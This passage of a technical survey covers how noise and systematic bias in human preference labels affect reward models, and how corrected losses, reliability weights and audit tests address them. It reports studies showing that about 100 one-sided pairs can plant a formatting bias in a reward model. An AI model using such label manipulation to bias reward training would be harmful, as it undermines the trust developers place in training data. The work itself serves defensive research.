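Shifting every rating did no measurable harm. The order of the answers stayed the same except for ties, and the upward and downward shifts roughly cancelled out. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as more ratings were shifted, so differences of up to four points may only reflect variation between training runs. By that standard, replacing 25% of ratings at random did no clear harm either, but replacing 50%, which reverses about 21% of preferences, did reduce accuracy.

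Afsharrad and colleagues credit the learned boundaries with absorbing the shifts. They didn't train a model without boundaries on the same corrupted ratings, so the boundaries may not have been necessary. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model ignores the strength of a preference, so only shifts into or out of a tie could affect it.

Shifting ratings in a consistent direction could do much more damage than shifting them at random. If every rating moved one level towards the longer answer, a slight preference for the shorter answer would become a tie, and a tie would become a slight preference for the longer one. The reward model could then learn to favor length, which it can't learn from random shifts.

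### Noise and the size of the dataset

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested whether more data can make up for noise. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used them to label up to 300,000 comparisons. Much smaller models then learned their own rewards from these labels. In the noisy version, the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. Each smaller model then picked from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

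Each model's best true reward grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation without noise and 95% to 96% with it, so noise didn't change the shape of the growth much. Noise may still have lowered the reward, because a lower curve can have the same shape.

Growth of this kind is slow. √(ln M) rises from 2.53 with 600 comparisons to 3.55 with 300,000, and another rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution:

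gain in true reward ≤ S√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where S is the standard deviation of those rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence from the base policy, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The limit is the same with or without noise. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing the policy to move further can't raise the limit, however well it optimizes the learned reward.

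Most of the wrong labels in this experiment were on close pairs, as in Wu's most harmful test. Wu reversed the label on every close pair, but under Bradley-Terry noise the better answer is preferred more than half the time, so the errors average out with enough data.

### A teacher with a different reward

A *teacher* is a model that supplies labels in place of people. It can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a teacher. Each answer had 20 features, and the true reward was a sum of them with weights w. The teacher used the weights w + μv, where v is a fixed vector of length 1 and μ sets the size of the bias. The learner had 50 human labels and 5,000 from the teacher.

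Suppose w also has length 1 and is at right angles to v, and the features are independent and normally distributed. With μ = 1, the teacher's reward weights point 45 degrees away from the true ones, and the teacher mislabels 25% of pairs. A learner with unlimited labels from this teacher would reproduce all of its mistakes, whereas random flips at the same rate would leave the learned weights pointing in the right direction.

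A slightly biased teacher can still be better than a few human labels. When μ was 0.4 or less, the researchers' method did about as well as training on the teacher's labels alone, and better than training on the 50 human labels. The method chooses how much weight to give the human labels. With unlimited teacher labels, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + V/n),

where B is the bias that the teacher introduces into each training step, n is the number of human labels in the step, and V is the part of their variance that the teacher's labels can't help to remove. With V = 1 and n = 50, the best weight is 0.33 for B = 0.1 and 0.93 for B = 0.5. Collecting more human labels shrinks V/n, but collecting more teacher labels doesn't shrink B.

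Frankel and colleagues also tried four actual models as teachers on a public preference dataset, with human labels for 5% of the pairs. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and teacher labels pooled | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

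Pooling helped with the two better teachers and hurt with the others. The last teacher was an untrained scoring layer, which agreed with people no more often than random labels would. Unlike random labels, though, its labels presumably follow a fixed, arbitrary rule applied to the text, which a reward model can learn. This may be why adding them lowered accuracy by 11 points.

ABC-Align scored 71% with the same teacher, five points better than human labels alone, even though the teacher's labels contained no useful information about people's preferences. Some of the method's advantage probably comes from something other than the teacher's knowledge, such as steadier training.

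### A few errors that follow a feature

A reward model can learn a bias from very few labels if they all favor the same feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a dataset of about 70,000 pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the formatting. Adding 0.14% of the data, roughly 100 pairs, with lists winning raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. Adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%, and adding 0.7% with bold text winning raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

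The added pairs had so much influence partly because nothing contradicted them. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* used a more mixed signal. It added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 20% of the training pairs, then tested the reward model on pairs where the worse answer began with the phrase.

| Share of the added phrases that were in preferred answers | Accuracy when the worse answer has the phrase | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
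|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| 70% | 83.1% | 85.2% |

Going from an even split to 70% caused a drop of only about two points, far less than the effect of the unopposed formatting pairs. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed in any condition, so a standard test would not have detected the bias.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast outside preference learning. Small language models learned from a mixture of correct and incorrect mathematics. They favored the correct version in 74.5% of test pairs when the errors were random, but in only 47.2% when the errors all followed one wrong rule.

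The share of altered labels therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage. Afsharrad and colleagues altered every rating with little effect, while Zhang and colleagues created a strong bias with less than 1% of the data. A designer learns more by asking whether wrong labels outnumber right ones for some kind of pair, how common such pairs are, and whether a reward model could recognize them from the text.

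## Testing a dataset for structured error

In those experiments, the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had corrupted them. The designer of a real dataset doesn't know which labels are wrong, but can change something that shouldn't matter, such as which answer comes first, and check whether people's judgments change by more than noise would explain.

### Six tests

The last column of the table assumes that evaluators are noisy but otherwise follow the Boltzmann model.

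| Test | Data needed | Statistic | Result from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | The same person judges the same pair twice, some time apart | Share of pairs with the same verdict both times | p² + (1 − p)², where p is the chance of picking the usual favorite |
| Swapped order | Pairs in random order, or each pair in both orders | Win rate of the first answer | 50% |
| Reworded instructions | Equivalent wordings, assigned at random | Difference in win rates or ratings | Zero on average |
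| One changed feature | Two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature | Win rate of the version with more of it | 50%, if the feature is worth nothing |
| Added third option | The same two answers with and without a third, shown to different people | Odds of choosing A over B | The same odds in both groups |
| Drift over a session | Times, evaluator identifiers and a random order of items | Change in the win rate of, say, longer answers | No change |

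Repeating items is the first test because it measures noise, which the other tests have to rule out. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, two independent choices would agree that often if each had an 80% chance of matching the person's usual preference, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. As the Boltzmann model would predict, agreement was higher where people had first called one answer much better (74%) than where they had called it slightly better (59%).

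Repeating items can't reveal a steady bias, because a person who always picks the longer answer agrees with themselves every time. Repeats are also a weak test of any one person's consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per evaluator, each at least 20 items after the original. With 20 repeats, someone who guesses has about a 13% chance of agreeing with themselves on 13 or more, while someone as consistent as the ten people above would agree with themselves on only 13.6 of them on average.

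The simplest check for order bias is to see whether the first answer wins about half the time when the order is random. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people chose the left-hand answer 50.8% of the time in one condition and 50.9% in the other. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

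People with opposite position habits could still average near 50% as a group. In *LLMAdBench*, the standard deviation between individuals was 5.3 points in one condition and 6.4 in the other. With about 49 comparisons per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, so these figures show no sign of individual position habits.

Showing each pair in both orders helps distinguish noise from position bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that noise alone reverses the verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. The language model Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Llama reversed 47.3%, which could come from noise or from a mild position bias.

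The direction of the reversals can distinguish noise from order bias. Suppose β = 1, A is better than B by Δ, and coming first adds b to an answer's log-odds. The odds of choosing A are then exp(Δ + b) when A comes first and exp(Δ − b) when it comes second. The ratio of these odds is exp(2b), which doesn't depend on Δ. It is also the ratio of "first answer both times" to "second answer both times". With noise alone this ratio is 1, and with b = 0.4 it is 2.2, even if reversals are rare.

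If evaluators see each pair in both orders and may call a tie, the designer should count a tie in only one order separately from a full reversal, as *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) does. Otherwise an evaluator who calls many ties will look more consistent than they are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines several checks by reversing the order when it repeats a pair and by including pairs of identical answers. This saves time, but if the verdict on a repeated pair changes, the designer can't tell whether the delay or the order caused it.

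Reworded instructions must keep the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but not a question about accuracy and one about both accuracy and completeness. If the wordings are equivalent, a person's verdicts should change no more between them than between exact repeats of the same wording.

Changing one feature shows whether it affects choices, but not whether it should. When evaluators also see a third option, random slips can move the odds between A and B towards even but not past it, so a reversal like the one in the battery experiment is clear evidence of context effects. To test for drift, the designer needs to check whether evaluators become less consistent during a session, which probably means they are tired, and whether they increasingly favor one kind of answer, which means their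 labels contain a structured error.

### How many judgments the tests need

To detect a departure of d from a 50% win rate, a designer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

independent judgments. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, which statisticians call 80% *power*. For a 3-point departure in order-swapped pairs, d = 0.03 and n is about 2,200. A 10-point departure takes about 200 judgments, and a 1-point departure takes almost 20,000.

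Tests that compare two groups need more judgments because both win rates are uncertain. Detecting a 3-point difference between two wordings takes about 4,400 judgments for each wording. If a third option shifts choices by 9 points, as the decoys did for beers and cars, about 480 people per group are enough. A test with prose answers would probably need more.

Judgments from the same person are not fully independent. If each person contributes m judgments with a correlation of ρ, the number of judgments required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 judgments each and a correlation of only 0.02, the requirement rises from 2,200 to about 4,300. Running all six tests also raises the risk of at least one false alarm, to 26% if the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate. A designer should therefore decide in advance which results would lead to action.

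### Why agreement is not enough

Most dataset papers report how often annotators agree, which doesn't separate noise from shared error. In the earlier example, answer A is better by 1 and answer B is 300 words longer. Two evaluators who each flip 20% of their labels agree 54% of the time, and two who share the length bias agree 53% of the time, but a majority vote can be trusted only with evaluators of the first kind. If B is 600 words longer, the biased evaluators agree 79% of the time, well above the 61% for evaluators with neither fault.

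Agreement between annotators varies across current datasets. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples.

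The first of these papers treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on the labels, but a model can exceed it. If all the pairs were equally hard, each expert would pick the more popular answer 83% of the time. A model that always picked the popular answer would then match a single expert 83% of the time, whether or not that answer was better.

Other datasets report a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so their figures aren't comparable with percentages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for 40,476 samples. Quality control can greatly raise kappa. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers checked the annotations. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) kept the three most similar annotations of each item and dropped items where people still disagreed widely, which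 raised kappa to 0.843, or to 0.878 when ties were also dropped. Discarding the annotations that disagree most raises agreement even if those annotations were right.

### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that designers should first ask whether a label expresses a preference at all. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- a *non-attitude*, from someone who has no opinion but has to answer
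- a *constructed preference*, which the person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out
- a *measurement artifact*, from a failure of the task, such as a misread answer
- a *genuine preference*, which may still be unsettled.

Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, and found 44 cases where someone had scored an identical reply twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

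These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and the classification depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. It was 19.9% of similar pairs in the main analysis but about 55% in a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold and far more pairs.

Their second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

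The averages suggest that ratings differed for different reasons in different pairs. Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so one wording seemed more harmful to people in general. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Those differences look more like noise. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have varied with identical wording.

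### Filtering and sincere minorities

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points is the difference in mean rating between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

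The verdicts came from simulated votes by five people. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when only consistent people voted and 11 changed when only inconsistent people did. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, so keeping only consistent people changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. For each theme, such as privacy or child harm, the researchers divided the variance of a person's ratings by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a careful person who rates them differently can look less consistent than someone who gives every prompt about child harm a 90. This may partly explain why the "consistent" people gave higher harm ratings.

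Filtering out inconsistent raters could remove people because of what they believe. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to see less harm, as did the less consistent half of raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics and politics hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude any of these groups disproportionately. But inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65, so the filter would exclude many people with permissive views, whatever their group.

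Filtering evaluators by their consistency on exact repeats is fairer than filtering them by their agreement with colleagues. Suppose 20% of evaluators sincerely prefer blunt answers and choose them 90% of the time, while the other 80% choose gentle answers 90% of the time. Evaluators in both groups would make the same choice on 82% of repeats, so a consistency filter would treat the groups alike. But majority evaluators would agree with a randomly chosen colleague 69% of the time and minority evaluators only 31%, so an agreement filter would remove the minority.

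Repeated labels can also miss structured error. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" may do so consistently, and only interviews or comparisons between groups would reveal it. They also suggest giving less consistent labels a lower weight instead of deleting them, but they didn't test whether filtering or weighting produces a better reward model.

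### An audit of working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a two-part test of their hypothesis about distressing work and comforting answers, with one part for labels and the other for the behavior of trained models.

Strain on evaluators could come from two sources, each of which should shift their labels in a different pattern. If evaluators carry the strain over from earlier work, such as labeling violent content, the shift should follow their assignment history. If it comes from distressing prompts in the preference task itself, the shift should grow during a session as the recent share of such prompts rises. The hypothesis that strain affects labels becomes weaker if the labels stay stable after adjustment for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. The most direct test would show whether evaluators' preference for unconditional reassurance rises with exposure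 to distressing material, but it needs records that companies keep private.

Outsiders can test the models with an audit of 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information, and borderline cases between emotional support and refusal. The auditor collects at least five responses to each prompt and measures, for example, how early the model validates the user's feelings and how often it does so compared with offering practical help. If the hypothesis is right, reassurance should be concentrated in responses to distressed users, whereas training towards a generally warm tone should raise warmth across all four kinds of prompt.

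The proposed pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. It can test whether the measures work but not whether evaluators' distress had any effect, partly because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in training.

Pooled labels are an inefficient way to detect the effect. In the earlier stress example, strain moved the affected labels by 15 points but the pooled win rate by only 3. Detecting a 3-point shift would take 2,200 independent judgments, or about 46,000 if evaluators work in groups of 200 with a within-group correlation of 0.1. An experiment that compared stressed and unstressed evaluators directly would need only about 170 independent judgments per condition, because the difference to detect would be the full 15 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose controlled studies of this kind but warn that such studies could retraumatize people and therefore need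 ethical review.

### What behavior cannot reveal

These tests can all show that something influences people's judgments, but calling the influence an error requires a further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't justify that assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behavior and contains all of the person's errors. For any behavior and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behavior. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the behavior. Even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

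A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. They prove that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behavior:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds.
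- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails.

Any explanation that fits the behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it, and these three contain almost nothing more. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version that is about equally simple. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise and choose well, or hate exercise and choose as badly as possible. The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry, because changing the signs of both β and the reward leaves their product unchanged.

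The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which changing a sign takes little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture. The simplicity rule fails even if the conjecture is false, because the rule doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

They conclude that modest assumptions about people might be enough. One method they cite starts by assuming that people are noisy but rational, then adjusts the planner to fit their systematic mistakes. Tasks with known answers, like those of Ghosal and colleagues, also help, provided that people err the same way elsewhere. The tests in this section need assumptions too. Hardly anyone would dispute that the true reward doesn't depend on which answer came first. It is much easier to dispute that the reward doesn't depend on length, or on a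 third option that may have taught the evaluator something.

### Identifying bias by intervention

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a narrower problem, in which an observer has to decide whether a user is biased. The user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail and learns from the results, while the observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time then seems to succeed 70% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer cannot tell the two apart, however many choices it sees. In simulations, their classifiers did no better than guessing.

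The observer could then intervene by making an option fail repeatedly. This can expose confirmation bias, in which the user explains away an option's failures more readily the more they already believe in it. An unbiased user gives up on the failing option, while a user with a strong confirmation bias stays with it. In simulations, the observer could tell the two apart with about 95% accuracy after 16 rounds if it could force the user's choices, and after 27 rounds if it could not.

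The method doesn't work for every bias. A user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly will see forced failures just as an unbiased user does. The method also relies on having only two kinds of user to choose between. Outside the simulation, someone who stays with a failing option may like it for other reasons, so the finding doesn't overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

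Biechy and colleagues didn't test real users, and they warn that 16 failures in a row could frustrate people or drive them away. They also want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. Swapping the order of two answers is also an intervention, but it deceives nobody and adds no work if the order is random from the start.

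## Fitting the noise level: one number, one per person, one per comparison

The easiest way to correct for evaluators' errors is to keep the scalar noise model and estimate the noise level instead of assuming it. A designer can fit one number for everybody, one for each person, or one for each comparison. All three options change how much weight a label gets, but only some can change which answer the label supports.

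### Calibrating β on a known reward

Because comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward, measuring β requires a task with a known reward. Ghosal and colleagues give people a reward, ask them to act or judge according to it, and choose the β that maximizes

Σ [βr(c) − ln Σ exp(βr(c′))].

The outer sum runs over the calibration choices, c is the option the person chose, and the inner sum runs over every option c′ they had. At the maximum, the model's predicted average reward equals the average reward of the person's actual choices. If someone picks the better of two options 73 times in 100 when the options differ in reward by 1, β = ln(73/27), or about 1. If they differ by 2, the same choices give a β of about 0.5. Someone who makes no mistakes gets an infinite β, so the calibration tasks have to be hard enough that people make some mistakes.

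Ghosal and colleagues simulated people in a 10 × 10 grid of colored squares, where a path's reward depended on the colors it crossed. The simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, or stop signals, which mark when a robot should abandon its planned path. They gave feedback five times for each of four known rewards, then five times for an unknown one. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means the best possible policy and 1 means no better than acting at random.

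When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average, and learning with it worked about as well as learning with the true β. The usual setting, β = 1, caused much more regret when people were noisier than that value implies, but did little harm when they were more reliable.

### Why a high guess is worse than a low one

Suppose a learner starts with equal probabilities for the true reward and its exact opposite, then sees a choice between two options whose rewards differ by 1. The table shows the probability it then gives to the true reward.

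| Assumed β | After a correct choice | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

A low β only slows the learner down if the person is always right, whereas a high β makes it nearly certain of something false if the person sometimes errs. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistake under the true reward shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βd), where d is the reward lost through the mistake. At a high enough β, one large mistake can therefore lead the learner to rule out the true reward.

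They also state that when a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the reward gap between two options could be either 1 or 2. A correct choice is always more likely under a gap of 2, even if the true gap is 1. A low β can also distort the size of the learned reward. In the simulations, assuming too low a β barely affected regret but increased the squared error of the learned reward. A low guess is therefore safer for choosing a policy than for measuring how much people care about something.

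The value of β also affects which feedback is worth collecting. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, but comparisons were more informative from noisy ones. A noisy demonstrator chooses among many actions, most of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can offer only the two options that would reveal the most.

### What a fitted β does for biased people

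Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people some of the biases that Chan and colleagues had formalized. Fitting β reduced regret from demonstrations under myopia and peak weighting but not under optimism. Even where it helped, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better. For simulated people with both myopia and peak weighting, the average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with the correct model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance.

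The fitted β for a myopic person was nearly the same for every reward, so a value from the calibration tasks also worked for the new task. For an optimist, it varied with the reward. Fitting also failed when the bias was so strong that every candidate reward explained the behavior about equally well. With a discount factor of 0.1, for example, the Boltzmann model fitted the behavior closely but couldn't identify the reward, so a close fit doesn't prove that the learned reward is right.

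Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as Boltzmann choosers does harm, but they had fixed β at 10, so their result is compatible with these gains. Calibration lowers β when people make serious mistakes, which keeps the learner from becoming too sure of a wrong reward. This helps most when data are scarce, as with five pieces of feedback, because with thousands of labels the learner becomes sure of the wrong reward anyway.

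The simulations also restricted the rewards to a fixed overall size, but a language reward model can produce scores of any size. In the earlier pair, answer A is better by 1 but wins only 37.8% of the time because B is 300 words longer. The fitted gap is −0.5 with β = 1 and −1 with β = 0.5, so lowering β for every label makes the mistake larger.

The evidence from real people is thin. Seven users gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, and the researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, but made little difference for comparisons, which the users nearly always got right. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request. Slippery controls probably produce errors closer to random noise than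 to a bias such as a preference for length. Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that calibration assumes people can adopt a reward they are given. That is easy with colored squares and much harder with, say, the qualities of a good essay.

### Correcting for a flip rate

The other scalar is the flip rate ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that cancels random flips on average. Let L(A, B) be the ordinary loss, −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)), for a label that prefers A to B. The aim is a corrected loss C whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label:

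(1 − ε)C(A, B) + εC(B, A) = L(A, B)
(1 − ε)C(B, A) + εC(A, B) = L(B, A).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

C(chosen, rejected) = [(1 − ε)L(chosen, rejected) − εL(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

For example, suppose ε = 20% and the model currently puts A ahead by 1. The ordinary loss on a label for A is 0.313. The corrected loss is −0.020 if the label is correct and 1.647 if it is flipped, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss.

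Minimizing the corrected loss is the same as replacing A's observed win rate q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) before computing the gap. The table shows the result for the earlier pair, whose true gap is 1, with an assumed flip rate ε of 20%.

| Fault in the labels | A's win rate | Fitted gap, uncorrected | Fitted gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips | 63.9% | 0.57 | 1 |
| Length bonus | 37.8% | −0.5 | −0.87 |
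| Both | 42.7% | −0.30 | −0.5 |

Random flips pull win rates towards 50%, and the correction reverses this exactly by moving every win rate further from 50%. When the errors depend on length, the same adjustment makes the win rates less accurate.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a similar result in simulations where the true preference was a weighted sum of features and the flips depended on an irrelevant feature. The correction reduced the relative error of the weights from 0.67 to 0.56, but their direction stayed about 34 degrees from the true one, compared with about 9 degrees when the labels were correct. Methods that model noise in other ways can also fail. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels to favor shorter answers. When at least 20% were flipped, Dr. DPO, which guards against the worst plausible noise,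 was less accurate than ordinary DPO.

Even with the correction, learning from randomly flipped labels takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much, which is 2.8 times at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%. The corrected loss also pushes the model harder towards each recorded label than the ordinary loss does, including the flipped ones, and relies on the correct labels outnumbering them. With only one label per pair, a flexible model can keep lowering the corrected loss indefinitely by widening the gaps between scores, so training needs some limit on the scores.

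The designer also has to know ε. For the pair with 20% flips, assuming 10% gives a gap of 0.72 and assuming 30% gives 1.71. At 39%, one published estimate for HH-RLHF, no finite gap fits. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation. In their test, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews from labels with 40% flips, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, from 0 to 1. The average reward was 0.99 with the correction, the same as with clean labels, and 0.88 with ordinary DPO.

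### Losses that do not need the flip rate

A *symmetric loss* satisfies ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for some constant K, where z is the score gap in favor of the chosen answer. Under random flips, its average is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

With a loss such as the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), random label flips only shrink the expected loss and add a constant, so the same reward minimizes it for any flip rate ε below one half. The sigmoid loss also never exceeds 1, so a single wrong label can't have a huge effect.

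*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was better, and on the UltraFeedback dataset. The digit columns show the accuracy of the learned reward. The UltraFeedback columns show how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

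| Loss | Digits, no added flips | Digits, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 89.8% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Corrected with the true flip rate | not tested | not tested | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 68.8% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss was better even without added flips, so tolerance of the added noise explains only part of its advantage on UltraFeedback. The flip-rate correction didn't help there, but Luo and colleagues found a benefit on the same dataset with a different model. With 20% of labels flipped, the correction raised the win rate from 41.7% to 46.6% against a model trained on clean labels.

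Symmetric losses preserve the order of the answers but not the size of the gaps between them. If A wins 51% of the time, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, just as it would if A won 99% of the time. On the pair with the length bonus, this loss would push B ahead as far as the model allows.

Nishimori and colleagues suggest that their theory covers evaluators who favor one model's answers regardless of quality. But they assume that flips don't depend on the answers, and flips caused by this kind of favoritism do. If the favored model has a recognizable style, a reward model can learn to reward that style.

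### One β for each person

A dataset that pools careful workers with people who click at random doesn't have to give them equal weight. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, model the probability that person s prefers A to B as

σ(βₛ(r(A) − r(B))),

with βₛ between −1 and 1. A reliable person has a β near 1, a random clicker has 0, and someone who deliberately gives wrong answers has a negative value. The algorithm needs no questions with known answers. It alternates between estimating each person's β from how well their choices match the current rewards and re-estimating the rewards with each person's choices weighted by β. In their experiments, it remained accurate with many random or hostile workers.

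Without known answers, though, the algorithm estimates reliability from each evaluator's agreement with the others. In the earlier example, 20% of evaluators sincerely choose blunt answers 90% of the time, and the other 80% choose gentle ones just as often. The best fit gives the minority a β equal and opposite to the majority's, so their votes for blunt answers count as strong evidence for gentle ones. Similarly, if most evaluators prefer length strongly enough to favor the worse answer, an evaluator without that bias gets a negative β.

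Limiting β to positive values would stop the algorithm from reversing these people's votes, but it would still discount them. Calibrating each person on tasks with known answers is safer, because their β then depends on their own mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead makes the equivalent of β a function of observed characteristics that affect how reliably someone judges. This pools data from people with similar characteristics, but it still assumes that evaluators differ only in reliability, not in what they value.

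### One β for each comparison

The same person may judge one pair well and fall for a bias in the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With the settings for their larger dataset, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, β is 0.998 when D = 0.2 and 0.002 when D = 0.6. In practice, the formula either keeps or discards most labels.

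A low β weakens the effect of a biased label but never reverses it. If g is the model's current score gap in favor of the chosen answer, the label pushes that gap up with strength βσ(−βg), which is never negative. When the two answers have equal scores, the strength is 0.5 for β = 1, 0.05 for β = 0.1, and zero for β = 0.

The order of the answers can still change if other labels favor the better one. Suppose A is better, but three labels favor B because of a bias and one favors A. The label for A keeps β = 1.

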